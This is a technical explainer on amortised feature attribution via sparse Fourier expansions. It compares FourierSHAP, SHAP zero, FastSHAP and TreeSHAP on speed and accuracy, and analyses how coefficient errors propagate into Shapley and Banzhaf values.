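The expectation depends on all of S, including features outside T, so those features can get credit too. It is a property of the data, so it can't be worked out from the model's coefficients, and it may differ for every coalition. Estimating it from matching rows soon fails as the number of features grows. Twenty binary features have over a million combinations of values, so a dataset of 10,000 rows covers at most 1% of them.

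*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) proves that computing SHAP values is #P-hard for logistic regression and for neural networks with sigmoid activations, so a general shortcut is unlikely. #P-hard means at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in the class NP. The result holds even when the features are independent and the two kinds of replacement coincide. It is consistent with the closed forms because their running time grows with the length of the coefficient list, and an exact list for such a model can be exponentially long. When the features are dependent, conditional SHAP values can be intractable even for linear regression, whose Fourier expansion on binary features has at most n + 1 terms. A short list therefore removes only the difficulty that comes from the model. Gorji and colleagues propose using the predictor's sparse Fourier approximation to find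 a tractable representation of the conditional distribution, but they have not yet developed such a method.

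## Speed and accuracy of explaining many inputs from one transform

Recovering the coefficients of a whole model can take millions of queries, but explaining an input afterwards takes none. This is amortised explanation, in which many inputs share the same initial queries. It is worthwhile only if there are enough inputs to explain.

Suppose the initial transform costs c_0 and each explanation from the finished list costs c_1. Suppose also that another method starts afresh on every input, at a cost of c_2 each time. For Q inputs, the totals are c_0 + c_1·Q and c_2·Q, so the transform is cheaper once Q exceeds the break-even number

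Q* = c_0 / (c_2 − c_1)

If c_1 is negligible, explaining Q inputs with the transform is Q/Q* times as fast as with the alternative. When the break-even number Q* is 60, the transform takes six times as long for 10 inputs and a tenth as long for 600. A reported speed-up is therefore hard to interpret without the number of inputs.

Fitting the spectrum of a single input's value function once yields the Shapley values, the Banzhaf values and every interaction index, with no need to estimate each one separately. But the coefficients can't be reused for the next input. In the attention-head study, 5,000 ablations took about two and a half hours, and a different set of exam questions would take another two and a half.

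### FourierSHAP on four datasets

Gorji and colleagues tested FourierSHAP on models with 13 to 236 binary features:

| Dataset | Features | What the model predicts | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entacmaea | 13 | Brightness of a fluorescent protein | Neural network |
| SGEMM | 40 | Running time of a matrix product on a GPU | Neural network |
| GB1 | 80 | Fitness of a protein with four variable sites | Random forest |
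| avGFP | 236 | Brightness of green fluorescent protein | Boosted trees |

FourierSHAP could query these models but had no access to their internals. Its first stage, the transform, searches for the k largest Fourier coefficients in time proportional to k. A larger k makes the list of coefficients more accurate but also slows each later explanation. For the tree ensembles, the list reproduced the model perfectly once k was large enough, because their spectra are truly sparse.

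Gorji and colleagues tested the list on uniformly random binary vectors and measured its accuracy by R², the share of the model's variance that the list explains. This is an odd test for GB1, where each site has 20 indicators, one for each amino acid. A random vector switches on about ten amino acids per site instead of one, so practically none of the test points are possible proteins. The accuracy of the SHAP values matters more, and the paper measures it separately.

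Measuring accuracy requires correct values to compare with. Gorji and colleagues obtained them by running KernelSHAP, which fits the regression of Charnes and colleagues to a sample of coalitions, and increasing the number of coalitions until the results stopped changing. On GB1, the results from the default sample size nearly matched those from a sample ten times as large (R² = 0.999). On Entacmaea, they could also compute exact values from all 2^13 coalitions, and both KernelSHAP and FourierSHAP matched them. The reference values are therefore reliable, at least for marginal replacement, which both methods use.

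For each model, the experiments varied the number of inputs and the number of background points between 10 and 40. FourierSHAP was 10 to 10,000 times faster than LinRegSHAP, a variant of KernelSHAP that reduces sampling noise and needs fewer queries. On the two neural networks, FourierSHAP was also 10 to 100 times faster than DeepLIFT and more accurate, even though DeepLIFT uses the network's internal activations.

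Larger runs on SGEMM give absolute times:

| Inputs | Background points | KernelSHAP | FourierSHAP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 35 s | 14 ms | 2,500 |
| 100 | 400 | 133 s | 57 ms | 2,300 |
| 400 | 100 | 69 s | 53 ms | 1,300 |
| 400 | 400 | 265 s | 213 ms | 1,240 |

These times almost certainly exclude the initial transform, which Gorji and colleagues time separately and describe as typically the most computationally demanding part. The growth in the times supports this. From the first row to the last, the work in the second stage grows 16-fold and FourierSHAP's time grows 15-fold, so any fixed time included in every run can be at most about a millisecond. The headline speedups of 10 to 10,000 times also cover only the second stage.

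The break-even number depends on how long the transform takes. With 400 background points, each explanation takes KernelSHAP about 0.66 seconds and FourierSHAP half a millisecond. FourierSHAP therefore needs about 90 explanations to make up for each minute spent on the transform, or about 5,400 for an hour. A bank that explains every loan decision would pass either number quickly, but someone who wants to understand one surprising prediction would be better off with KernelSHAP.

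Some of FourierSHAP's speed comes from hardware. Its formula is a long sum of independent terms, which suits a GPU, and all of its arithmetic ran on one. In the KernelSHAP runs, the GPU evaluated the neural networks, but the regression for each input ran on the CPU. The closed form has an advantage here because a sum is easier to parallelise than a constrained regression, but the speedup ratios would be smaller on a machine without a GPU.

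### Tree ensembles

The exact Fourier expansion of a decision tree can be computed recursively from the tree's structure, so no search for coefficients is necessary. Each node's expansion is built from those of its two branches. The natural comparison is with TreeSHAP, which also computes exact Shapley values from the structure of the trees.

Gorji and colleagues fitted random forests of 20 trees to all four datasets, with maximum depths from 3 to 8, and explained 100 inputs against 100 background points. They compared FourierSHAP with TreeSHAP and three faster versions of it, one of which runs on a GPU. On Entacmaea and SGEMM, FourierSHAP was at least an order of magnitude faster than the original TreeSHAP at every depth. On GB1 and avGFP, it was much faster for shallow trees, but its advantage shrank as the trees got deeper.

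The length of the coefficient list explains this. A tree of depth d has at most 4^d coefficients, so 20 trees have at most 1,280 at depth 3 and about 1.3 million at depth 8. Entacmaea has only 13 features, so its list can't exceed 8,192 coefficients at any depth. With 80 or 236 features, the list can grow much longer.

Gorji and colleagues slightly shortened the exact coefficient lists for this test by dropping coefficients below 0.005, provided that the rest kept 99.95% of the sum of squares. The resulting SHAP values agreed with TreeSHAP's with an R² of at least 0.99, so the pruning reduced accuracy only slightly. The speed comparison is therefore between a very good approximation and TreeSHAP's exact calculation.

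### SHAP zero on biological sequences

Tsui and colleagues tested SHAP zero, which works directly with the letters of a sequence, on three models. TIGER predicts how well a guide RNA for the enzyme Cas13d binds to its target. inDelphi predicts how a cell repairs its DNA after the enzyme Cas9 cuts it. Tranception is a protein language model with 700 million parameters, which they tested by varying ten sites of green fluorescent protein.

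The comparison methods were KernelSHAP for Shapley values and SHAP-IQ, a sampling method, for Faith-Shap interactions. The times per sequence are total running times divided by the number of sequences, so SHAP zero's times include a share of the initial transform. The break-even numbers follow from these times if we count all of SHAP zero's running time as part of the initial transform, which makes the numbers slightly too high.

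| | TIGER | inDelphi | Tranception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | 26 | 40 | 10 |
| Letters per site | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Queries for the transform | 4 million | 6 million | 0.8 million |
| R² of the surrogate | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Correlation with KernelSHAP | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Sequences explained by SHAP zero | 1,038 | 134 | 200 |
| SHAP zero, time per sequence | 6.5 s | 40 min | 5.2 min |
| KernelSHAP, time per sequence | 109 s | 55 min | 17.7 min |
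| SHAP-IQ, time per sequence | 2 h | 37 h | 38 min |
| Break-even with KernelSHAP | 62 | 98 | 59 |
| Break-even with SHAP-IQ | 1 | 3 | 28 |

(The query counts come from the paper's own formula. Its discussion section gives the figures for TIGER and inDelphi the other way round.)

The speed-up over KernelSHAP was 17-fold for TIGER and only 1.4-fold for inDelphi, mostly because Tsui and colleagues explained 1,038 sequences for TIGER and only 134 for inDelphi. The break-even numbers are of similar size, at 62 for TIGER and 98 for inDelphi. With 1,038 sequences, the speed-up on inDelphi would have been almost 11-fold.

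For interactions, SHAP zero's transform saves time once there are more than one or two sequences to explain. Its entire run on TIGER took just under two hours, about as long as SHAP-IQ needed for one sequence. Explaining all 1,038 sequences with SHAP-IQ would have taken more than 80 days, so Tsui and colleagues ran it on eight of them, and on four for inDelphi. Computing a separate spectrum for each input would be a stronger competitor than SHAP-IQ. If each spectrum took 5,000 queries, as for the attention heads, the 4 million queries SHAP zero used on TIGER would be enough for 800 inputs, and each spectrum would also yield all the interaction indices for its input.

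The break-even number is much higher when SHAP zero is compared with methods that use the model's internal structure. DeepSHAP, which uses a network's structure to compute approximate SHAP values, took less total time than SHAP zero on the 1,038 TIGER sequences. Tsui and colleagues estimate, by extrapolating from the running times, that SHAP zero becomes faster after about 25,000 sequences. However, DeepSHAP doesn't provide interactions and can't be used on a model that one can only query.

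### How accurate are SHAP zero's explanations?

An R² of 0.55 means that TIGER's list leaves almost half of the variance on random sequences unexplained. Tsui and colleagues also tested the lists on real sequences, which are more relevant, by using them to predict laboratory results. For 1,038 guides, the TIGER list's predictions had a correlation of 0.58 with the measured scores, compared with 0.44 for a linear model and 0.48 for a model with pairwise interactions. For 84 inDelphi sequences, the corresponding correlations were 0.74, 0.37 and 0.47.

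Tsui and colleagues conclude that higher-order interactions matter in both models. However, the lists also had the advantage of drawing on millions of queries to a trained network, while the linear and pairwise models were fitted to the network's much smaller training set. Fitting a pairwise model to the same queries would have tested more cleanly how much the higher orders add.

Known biology provides a further check. Cells read the coding parts of DNA in groups of three letters, so a deletion shifts the reading frame unless its length is a multiple of three. inDelphi predicts how often this shift happens. After a cut, a cell often repairs DNA by lining up two copies of a short motif, one on each side of the cut, and deleting one copy and everything between them. If the copies start four letters apart, the repair deletes four letters and shifts the frame, whereas copies that start three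 letters apart leave the frame intact.

SHAP zero's interactions have the right signs in both cases. When the letters GC occur at sites 17–18 and again at 21–22, the four sites have a positive interaction of about 2.0. When TC occurs at 18–19 and again at 21–22, the interaction is about −5.6. SHAP-IQ could not have found these four-site interactions because the computation required limited it to sets of three. About 55% of SHAP zero's interactions were within three letters of the cut, compared with 17% of SHAP-IQ's.

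### What the correlation with KernelSHAP measures

The correlations of 0.83 and 0.84 depend on more than SHAP zero's accuracy, because the two methods estimate different quantities and would disagree even if both calculations were exact. SHAP zero replaces absent letters with uniformly random ones, while KernelSHAP took them from real sequences (30 training sequences each for TIGER and inDelphi, and 79 laboratory variants for Tranception).

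The size of this effect is clearest for Tranception, where the other sources of error are small. Ten sites give only 1,024 coalitions, so KernelSHAP can cover them all, and SHAP zero's list explains 97% of the variance on random sequences. The two methods' SHAP values have a correlation of 0.97 but still differ greatly. At site 4, the average SHAP value for leucine is 0.074 from SHAP zero and 0.008 from KernelSHAP, and for aspartic acid it is −0.044 and −0.107.

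Both values drop by about 0.065. An additive model would behave exactly this way, since its SHAP value for a site is the effect of the letter there minus the average effect of the background letters. Changing the background shifts all letters at a site by the same amount. A uniform shift does not affect correlation, so correlation stays high even when many values change sign. KernelSHAP gave a positive average to only ten combinations of site and amino acid, one per site. The laboratory variants mostly share the same few amino acids, and almost any other choice looks harmful by comparison.

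A biologist could draw opposite conclusions from the two sets of values. Leucine at site 4 is a large improvement over a random amino acid, but it changes almost nothing relative to the laboratory variants, presumably because most of them already have it.

The two methods agree less well on interactions. On Tranception, their second-order Faith-Shap scores had a correlation of only 0.61, even though SHAP-IQ had enough evaluations to cover every coalition. One likely reason is that the methods used different backgrounds. Another is that interactions in this model are much smaller than single effects, so the 3% of variance that the list misses could contain a good part of them.

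The interaction correlations for TIGER and inDelphi, 0.79 and 0.74, are harder still to interpret. SHAP zero's lists contained sets of more than three sites, so its Faith-Shap scores have a higher maximum order than SHAP-IQ's, and Faith-Shap scores generally change with the maximum order. Tsui and colleagues also accepted SHAP-IQ's estimates once their R² with the estimates from the largest sample exceeded 0.6, which leaves considerable noise. On TIGER, the comparison covers only the sets that both methods scored, which were 95% of SHAP zero's sets but 5% of SHAP-IQ's.

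Approximation error should be separable from the difference in backgrounds. The Fourier coefficients do not depend on the background, and the presence-probability integral from the previous section also works when the factors are complex numbers instead of signs. One could therefore compute SHAP values from the same list of coefficients with KernelSHAP's own background sequences, and any remaining disagreement would come from errors in the list or from KernelSHAP's sampling. Tsui and colleagues suggest instead that using the training distribution would require new sparse Fourier algorithms. Such algorithms could still help, because a list fitted to random sequences may be less accurate near natural ones.

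### Networks trained to output Shapley values

Another way to amortise is to train a neural network that takes an input and outputs its Shapley values directly. Both papers compare with FastSHAP, a method of this kind that Jethani and colleagues introduced in 2021. Each training step picks an input and a random coalition S, computes f(S), and adjusts the network so that f(∅) plus its outputs for the members of S comes closer to f(S). The probability of picking S is proportional to its weight in the regression of Charnes and colleagues. A network that minimised this error perfectly would therefore output the exact Shapley values for every input.

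After training, FastSHAP explains each input with a single pass through its network. Its running time has the same form as that of a Fourier transform, with training time in place of c_0, but it learns the attributions rather than the model. In the version that Gorji and colleagues tested, f(S) averages over a fixed set of background points, so each new set requires a new network. FourierSHAP can keep its list of Fourier coefficients and change only the sum over background points.

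Gorji and colleagues report that training each FastSHAP network took 2 to 18 minutes on Entacmaea, 47 to 249 on SGEMM, 42 to 207 on GB1 and 11 to 62 on avGFP. The times vary irregularly because training stopped once the error stopped improving. Gorji and colleagues describe the Fourier transform as considerably faster. On SGEMM with 40 background points, training took between 91 and 173 minutes, while KernelSHAP needed about 0.45 seconds per input. FastSHAP would therefore break even with KernelSHAP after roughly 12,000 to 23,000 explanations, and would need retraining for a different background.

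At similar speeds, FourierSHAP was more accurate than FastSHAP on three of the four datasets. It was also easier to control, because raising k reliably improved its values, whereas enlarging FastSHAP's network sometimes improved accuracy and sometimes reduced it. To get good results from FastSHAP, Gorji and colleagues tried three network sizes and different numbers of coalitions per input, and paired each coalition with its complement to reduce noise.

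On the sequence models, FastSHAP ran faster than SHAP zero but produced almost useless values. Tsui and colleagues found correlations with KernelSHAP of −0.39 on TIGER, 0.08 on inDelphi and 0.03 on Tranception. They attribute these poor correlations to the fact that a sequence model's output can depend heavily on a few sites, whereas hiding a few pixels in an image rarely matters. They argue that FastSHAP would have to see nearly all combinations of the important sites to learn the effect of hiding them.

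This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Tsui and colleagues adapted code written for classification to a regression task and kept most of the default settings from an image dataset, but they tuned SHAP zero's threshold for keeping coefficients. The correlation of −0.39 may also reflect a fault in the set-up rather than a limit of the method, since a network that had learned nothing should score near zero.

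FastSHAP and KernelSHAP also treat hidden features differently. In this version of FastSHAP, a second network learns to predict the model's output from a partly hidden input. The best such prediction is the average output given the visible features, which is conditional replacement. KernelSHAP uses marginal replacement. This difference alone is unlikely to produce a negative correlation, but it makes perfect agreement impossible.

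Developers of competing methods ran both comparisons. The results from Gorji and colleagues are more informative because the team tuned FastSHAP and measured all methods against converged values for the same background. These results support the narrower conclusion that a Fourier list is usually more accurate on tabular models at the same speed and takes much less computation to adapt to a new background. Neither paper tests the other's Fourier method, so there is no direct evidence on whether SHAP zero's four-letter transform or FourierSHAP with one-hot encoding works better for a DNA model.

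## How errors in the coefficients reach the attributions

The conversion formulas are exact for any list of coefficients, so errors in the attributions come from errors in the list. A recovered coefficient can have the wrong value because the queries were noisy or too few. The list can also omit a nonzero coefficient or include one for a set whose true coefficient is zero.

One formula covers all these cases. Let F̂(T) be the estimated coefficient, which is zero for any set outside the list, and let E(T) = F̂(T) − F(T). For a missed coefficient, E(T) is −F(T), and for a false one it is F̂(T). Every attribution is linear in the coefficients, so its error is the same formula applied to E:

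error in β_i = −2 · E({i})

error in φ_i = −2 · Σ_{T∋i, |T| odd} E(T) / |T|

error in m(S) = (−2)^|S| · Σ_{T⊇S} E(T)

Suppose a list of recovered Fourier coefficients wrongly includes the triple {1,2,3} with a coefficient of 0.1. Each member's Shapley value is then off by −0.067, while the Banzhaf values stay the same because they depend only on degree-1 coefficients. Converting the list to Möbius form spreads the error to the coefficients of all eight subsets of the triple. The error grows in magnitude with subset size, from 0.1 for the empty set to −0.8 for the triple.

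The loss in fit does not reliably indicate the error in the Shapley values. In the three-player game, dropping both pair coefficients lowers R² from 1 to 0.6 but leaves every Shapley value exact, because errors in even-degree Fourier coefficients do not affect Shapley values. Dropping the triple coefficient lowers R² only to 0.8 but raises each Shapley value by 2/3.

More queries reduce noise, but they cannot recover coefficients that the surrogate does not include. Fumagalli and colleagues point out that Shapley values from a surrogate of the wrong form can stay wrong even with unlimited queries, so some newer estimators add a correction.

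### Noise in the recovered values

Suppose the list contains the right sets, and the errors in their coefficients are independent with mean zero and variance σ². The variance of each score is then σ² times the sum of the squared weights in its formula. Here s and t are the sizes of S and T, and T runs over the recovered sets.

| Score | Variance |
|---|---|
| Banzhaf value of player i | 4σ² |
| Shapley value of player i | 4σ² · Σ 1/t², over the odd-degree sets T that contain i |
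| Banzhaf interaction of S | 4^s · σ² |
| Shapley interaction of S | 4^s · σ² · Σ 1/(t−s+1)², over the supersets T of S with t−s even |
| Möbius coefficient of S | 4^s · σ² · (number of recovered supersets of S, including S) |

If a player appears in the list on its own, in ten triples and in five sets of five, its Banzhaf value has a standard deviation of 2σ and its Shapley value has a standard deviation of about 3σ. Its Möbius coefficient has a standard deviation of 8σ, because all 16 errors enter with full weight.

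In practice, errors in the coefficients are rarely independent. The algorithm of Kang and colleagues distributes all 2^n coefficients over 256 bins, in three ways, and measures only signed sums over each bin. If one large coefficient dominates a bin, a decoder can identify the set it belongs to, but the small coefficients in the bin still distort the large coefficient's estimated value. This happens even when the queries are noiseless. One small coefficient can distort several large ones, so their errors are dependent. The variance of a score is then a double sum over sets, with each covariance multiplied by the two sets' weights.

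Leaving out the covariances can make variance estimates badly wrong, especially after a conversion. Suppose all eight Fourier coefficients of a three-player game carry independent noise with variance σ². Player 1's Shapley value then has a variance of 4σ² · (1 + 1/9), or about 4.4σ². In Möbius form, the same value is m({1}) + m({1,2})/2 + m({1,3})/2 + m({1,2,3})/3, and these four coefficients have variances of 16σ², 32σ², 32σ² and 64σ². Treating them as independent gives the Shapley value a variance of about 39σ², almost nine times too much. The Möbius coefficients are computed from some of the same noisy Fourier coefficients, so most of their errors cancel when we combine them.

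### Carrying a model's own uncertainty through

Some models come with the covariances that this calculation needs. A Gaussian process predicts a probability distribution for each output instead of a single number. In a functional ANOVA Gaussian process, the predicted function is a sum of components, one for each set of features. Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes*, define the value of a coalition as the sum of the components inside it. The components at a given input are therefore the Möbius coefficients, and each one is now a random variable. A feature's Shapley value is random too, with variance

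Var(φ_i) = Σ_{T∋i} Σ_{T'∋i} Cov( m(T), m(T') ) / ( |T| · |T'| )

The components are independent under the prior, but the training data link them. Observations constrain the sum of the components, so if one component is too high, another is often too low. The covariance terms capture this effect.

With d features, the double sum has 4^(d−1) terms. Mohammadi and colleagues avoid listing them with a recursion that adds up all sets of the same size at once, so the total time grows with d². The recursion works because the kernel of a set, which measures how similar two inputs are on the set's features, is a product of single-feature kernels with a scale that depends only on the set's size. The mean Shapley values sum to the mean prediction minus the mean of the constant component, which is a version of the efficiency property.

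One could apply the same double sum to a recovered list, using the covariances from the regression that fitted the coefficients. The resulting error bars would cover only noise in the listed coefficients, so they would be too narrow if the list missed any sets. The Gaussian process has a similar limitation, because the accuracy of its variances depends on how well its assumptions fit the function.

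### Why directly estimated Möbius coefficients are noisy

Queries can be noisy when a model samples its answers or when each query averages over a few random background points. Let v be the noise variance of a single query. A Möbius coefficient m(S) is a sum of 2^|S| outputs with weights of ±1, so its variance is 2^|S| · v. A Fourier coefficient is an average, so its variance is v/2^n if we query every coalition once, or roughly v/M if we fit a short list of coefficients to M random coalitions.

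Kang and colleagues give this difference as the reason an earlier algorithm for sparse Möbius coefficients, from *Learning to Understand* (2024), fails in practice. The 2024 paper includes an extension to noise, but it assumes a fixed signal-to-noise ratio and adds the noise to the subsampled Möbius coefficients, after the step that would amplify it.

Kang and colleagues recommend recovering a Fourier list and deriving the AND terms from it. The benefit comes from the short list as well as the basis. If we converted all 2^n noisy Fourier coefficients, m(S) would sum over 2^(n−|S|) supersets of S and have a variance of 4^|S| · 2^(n−|S|) · v/2^n, which is 2^|S| · v again. With a short list, the sum includes only the few supersets on the list. For a triple with ten recovered supersets and 5,000 queries, the variance falls from 8v to about 0.13v.

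The factor 4^|S| remains, so the Möbius coefficients of large sets are still unreliable after conversion. With the same 5,000 queries, the coefficient of a ten-player set has a variance of about 210v if no larger set containing it was recovered. It is therefore better to compute Shapley values directly from the recovered Fourier coefficients, and to convert to Möbius coefficients only when those are of interest.

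### A nearly perfect fit with wrong Shapley values

Noise is often less of a problem than the coefficients that the list leaves out. The usual measure of their total effect is the surrogate's root-mean-square error over all coalitions, which we call ε. By Parseval's identity, ε² is the sum of all the E(T)². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the error of a Shapley value:

|error in φ_i| ≤ 2 · √( Σ_{k odd} C(n−1, k−1) / k² ) · ε

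The binomial coefficient counts the sets of size k that contain player i. The factor in front of ε is about 6.9 for 10 players and 105 for 20. It grows roughly like 2^(n/2+1)/n, so for the 96 attention heads it is about 6 × 10^12. For a Banzhaf value, the factor is 2 for any number of players.

A simple example comes within a factor of about two of the bound. Take a function of 20 players with variance 1, and add a term that equals 1 when all 20 players are present and 0 otherwise. Suppose the surrogate reproduces everything except this term. It is wrong on one coalition out of 1,048,576, so its R² is about 0.999999. The missing term has a Möbius coefficient of 1, which the 20 players share equally, so each Shapley value is off by 0.05 and their sum is off by 1. Each Banzhaf value is off by only about 0.000002.

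Kang and colleagues measure R² on 10,000 random masks. With 20 players, such a sample has about a 1% chance of including the full coalition, so the test would usually show a perfect fit even if the recovered function were wrong on that coalition and correct on all others. The full coalition is the original input, so it is also the one we most want to explain.

This happens because the Shapley value weights coalitions unequally. In the formula for player i's value, four coalitions have a weight of 1/20 or −1/20: the empty one, the full one, the one with only i present and the one with only i absent. A typical coalition, with ten players, has a weight of about ±0.0000005. The four extreme coalitions account for 94% of the sum of squared weights but hardly affect an average over all coalitions.

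The missing term has a Fourier coefficient of size 2^(−20) on every set of players. Each coefficient is far too small for any algorithm to detect, but the odd-degree ones all have the same sign, so their effects on a Shapley value add up. If the missed coefficients had independent random signs, the typical Shapley error would be at most 2ε. Errors concentrated on a few extreme coalitions are more dangerous because the signs of their coefficients align.

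*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) derives worst-case bounds on the attribution errors of all players together. Converted to use the root-mean-square error ε, the bounds on the length of the vector of attribution errors are √(2/n) · 2^(n/2) · ε for Shapley values, or 324ε for 20 players, and 2ε for Banzhaf values. For Shapley values, the worst error raises the output for the full coalition and lowers the output for the empty one by the same amount.

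Some of this sensitivity is unavoidable for any efficient rule, because its attributions must sum to f(all players) − f(∅), so errors in those two values carry over to the attributions. Lin and colleagues prove that the Shapley value has the smallest worst-case factor among the efficient rules that average marginal contributions.

The difference between the two values disappears if the surrogate is within ε of the model on every coalition. Each marginal contribution is then off by at most 2ε, and so is any average of them. However, an R² on random masks does not establish such a bound.

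### A negative fit with correct Shapley values

The reverse also happens in the film-review test of Kang and colleagues. With SHAP values, the prediction for a masked review is a constant plus the scores of the unmasked words.

| Words in the review | R² of SHAP values | R² of Banzhaf values | R² of the Fourier list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–15 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| 16–31 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 64–127 | −1.17 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
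| 256–511 | −6.77 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| 1,024–2,047 | −17.31 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

A negative R² means that always predicting the mean output would be more accurate. With an R² of −17.31, the squared error is about 18 times the variance of the output. Kang and colleagues explain that SHAP values are meant to add up to the output for the unmasked text, not to predict the output for masked texts.

A simple example shows how exact Shapley values can score this badly. Let f(S) be the square of the fraction of players present. By symmetry, every Shapley value is 1/n. If the prediction starts from f(∅) = 0, as in KernelSHAP, and adds the Shapley values of the players present, it equals the fraction itself. With half the players present, the prediction is 0.5 and the true value is 0.25. Random masks nearly always keep about half the players, so the error stays near 0.25 while the variance of the output shrinks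 as n grows. The R² is therefore about −3.4 for 20 players and −248 for 1,000.

In this example, the Banzhaf values are also 1/n, and only the constant is wrong. With the best constant, the same Shapley values would have an R² of about 0.98 for 20 players.

The offset probably explains much of the downward trend in the table, but estimation error must contribute too. For the longest reviews, KernelSHAP estimated more than 1,000 scores from about 43,000 masks, and small errors across the scores add up. The table does not separate the two effects. Because R² has no lower limit, a few very negative values can also dominate an average. For reviews of 16 to 31 words, estimated third-order Shapley–Taylor scores had an average R² of −711.

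These R² values are a fair comparison of the scores as models of random masking. They don't show whether the SHAP values are accurate.

### How robust Banzhaf values are

Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, arrived at the Banzhaf value while trying to rank training examples by usefulness. Their players are data points, and f(S) is the accuracy of a network trained on S. Training involves randomness, so two runs on the same data give different accuracies, and they asked how much of this noise a ranking can withstand.

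Their theorem covers semivalues, the rules that average marginal contributions with weights depending only on coalition size. Suppose that, for every coalition size, adding player i instead of player j gives a value that is higher by at least τ on average. The safety margin is the size of the smallest change to f that can reverse the ranking of such a pair, where size means the Euclidean length of the vector of all 2^n changes. Wang and Jia prove that the Banzhaf value has the largest safety margin of all semivalues. Their formulas for the three best-known rules are

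leave-one-out: τ

Shapley: τ · (n−1) / √( Σ_{k=1}^{n−1} 1/C(n−2, k−1) )

Banzhaf: τ · 2^(n/2−1)

For 20 players, these are τ, about 13τ and 512τ. All three appear to be too large by a factor of √2, which doesn't affect the comparison between the rules. For leave-one-out, for example, raising one output by τ/2 and lowering another by τ/2 is enough, and this change has length τ/√2. As in the all-present example, the most damaging change targets the coalitions with the largest weights, but the Banzhaf value gives every coalition the same weight.

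If a surrogate has root-mean-square error ε, the degree-1 formula guarantees that two players are in the correct order when their estimated Banzhaf values differ by more than 2√2 · ε. This guarantee is useful when the fit is very good. On the longest film reviews, however, R² is 0.71, so ε is 0.54 standard deviations of the output and the gap would have to exceed 1.5 standard deviations. Few pairs of words can differ by that much.

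Wang and Jia also measured stability on the CIFAR-10 image dataset by repeating the valuation five times with different random seeds and comparing the rankings. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.86 for Banzhaf values, 0.04 for Shapley values and 0.001 for leave-one-out. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (2025) tested how rankings change when the user switches to another measure of model performance. Banzhaf rankings were again the most stable on nearly every dataset.

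A more stable score can still be less useful. When Wang and Jia used the scores to find mislabelled examples, Banzhaf values did best overall, but Shapley values did better on 4 of the 13 datasets. The theorem also concerns the worst possible noise of a given size, which ordinary training noise may not resemble. For explaining a prediction, the main drawback of Banzhaf values is that they give almost no weight to the region near the full coalition. This makes them robust to errors there, but they may be the wrong quantity to estimate if the question is about the intact input.

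### When the list describes the whole model

The errors behave better when the list describes the model itself and absent features are independent fair coin flips. A feature's Shapley value at input x is then Σ_{T∋i} ĥ(T) · (−1)^⟨T,x⟩ / |T|. Parity functions are orthogonal over random inputs, so the error has a mean square of

Σ_{T∋i} E(T)² / |T|²

where E(T) is now the error in the model's coefficient. This sum can't exceed the surrogate's own mean-square error, which is the sum of all the E(T)². Adding up the mean-square errors of all features gives Σ_T E(T)²/|T| over the nonempty sets, which is still within the same limit.

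An accurate surrogate therefore gives accurate Shapley values for most inputs. Suppose again that the surrogate misses a term that equals 1 only when all 20 features are 1. Each Shapley value is still off by 0.05 at that input, but the root-mean-square error over all inputs is only 0.00007. The Shapley values of a value function always depend heavily on the full and empty coalitions, whereas a random input is unlikely to be the one where the surrogate fails.

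The same bound applies to SHAP zero, whose background is also uniform. TIGER's list had an R² of 0.55, so the mean-square errors of all 26 sites sum to at most 45% of the model's variance. But this bound only covers the average over random sequences, and the surrogate may be more or less accurate on real guide RNAs.

Surrogate errors at the background point also affect the attributions. Suppose every explanation uses the same single background point and the surrogate is off by 1 there. The sum of the Shapley values is then off by 1 for every input on which the surrogate is correct. If the surrogate is correct everywhere else, an input that differs from the background in ten features gets an error of 0.1 on each of them.

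### What Morales's theorem guarantees

Morales proves a bound for individual inputs. Like the closed form, it requires independent features, and every value of every feature must have a positive probability under the background distribution. The surrogate keeps some terms of the expansion in the functions Ψ_k exactly and drops the rest. Then

|error in φ_i at x*| ≤ √( Σ w_k² ) · ‖r‖

where both the sum and the remainder r cover only the dropped terms. ‖r‖ is the root mean square of r under the background distribution. The weight w_k is |Ψ_k(x*)|/|k| if Ψ_k involves feature i and 0 otherwise, with |k| the number of features that Ψ_k involves. The proof applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the closed form for Shapley values. It also covers noise in the kept coefficients if both sums include every coefficient with an error.

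Morales calls this result Lipschitz continuity, meaning the error is at most a constant times ‖r‖, but the constant can be large. For uniform binary features, every |Ψ_k(x*)| is 1, and dropping nearly all terms of a 20-feature model gives a constant of about 75. For the missing all-ones term, ‖r‖ is 0.00098, so the bound is 0.073. The bound is close to the true error at the worst input, 0.05, but is about 1,000 times the typical error.

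The theorem does not cover a value function that replaces absent words with a fixed placeholder, because the background is then a single point and all other values have probability zero. The bound becomes useless as the background distribution approaches this case. For example, if each feature equals 1 with probability 0.01 and x* is all ones, a basis function of one feature has a value of about 10 at x*, and one of five features has a value of about 97,500.

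If we instead treat presence and absence as fair coin flips and apply the theorem to the value function, the bound applies to the Shapley values of a different game, in which an absent word is masked only half of the time.

Morales also considers models drawn at random from a Gaussian process, which describes very wide untrained networks. When the dropped coefficients are independent with variances s_k, the bound on the expected error is √(Σ w_k²) · √(Σ s_k), while the exact root-mean-square error is √(Σ w_k² · s_k). For uniform binary features, the root-mean-square error is never larger than the typical size of the remainder. Random omissions are therefore much less harmful than in the worst case, as with a single value function.

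In the stroke experiment, Morales found that the Fourier-based values closely matched KernelSHAP's and took this as support for the theorem. The comparison averages absolute values over the patients in each age group, so it is good evidence of accuracy on average but could hide large errors for individual patients.

### A cheap check and a stronger one

R² on random masks can miss serious errors, so it helps to test a surrogate where Shapley values are most sensitive. The test that needs the fewest queries, only two, compares the sum of the estimated Shapley values with f(all players) − f(∅), computed from the model's own outputs. The gap, defined as the sum minus this difference, equals the surrogate's error on the full coalition minus its error on the empty one. In the all-present example, the gap is −1, so the test detects the problem.

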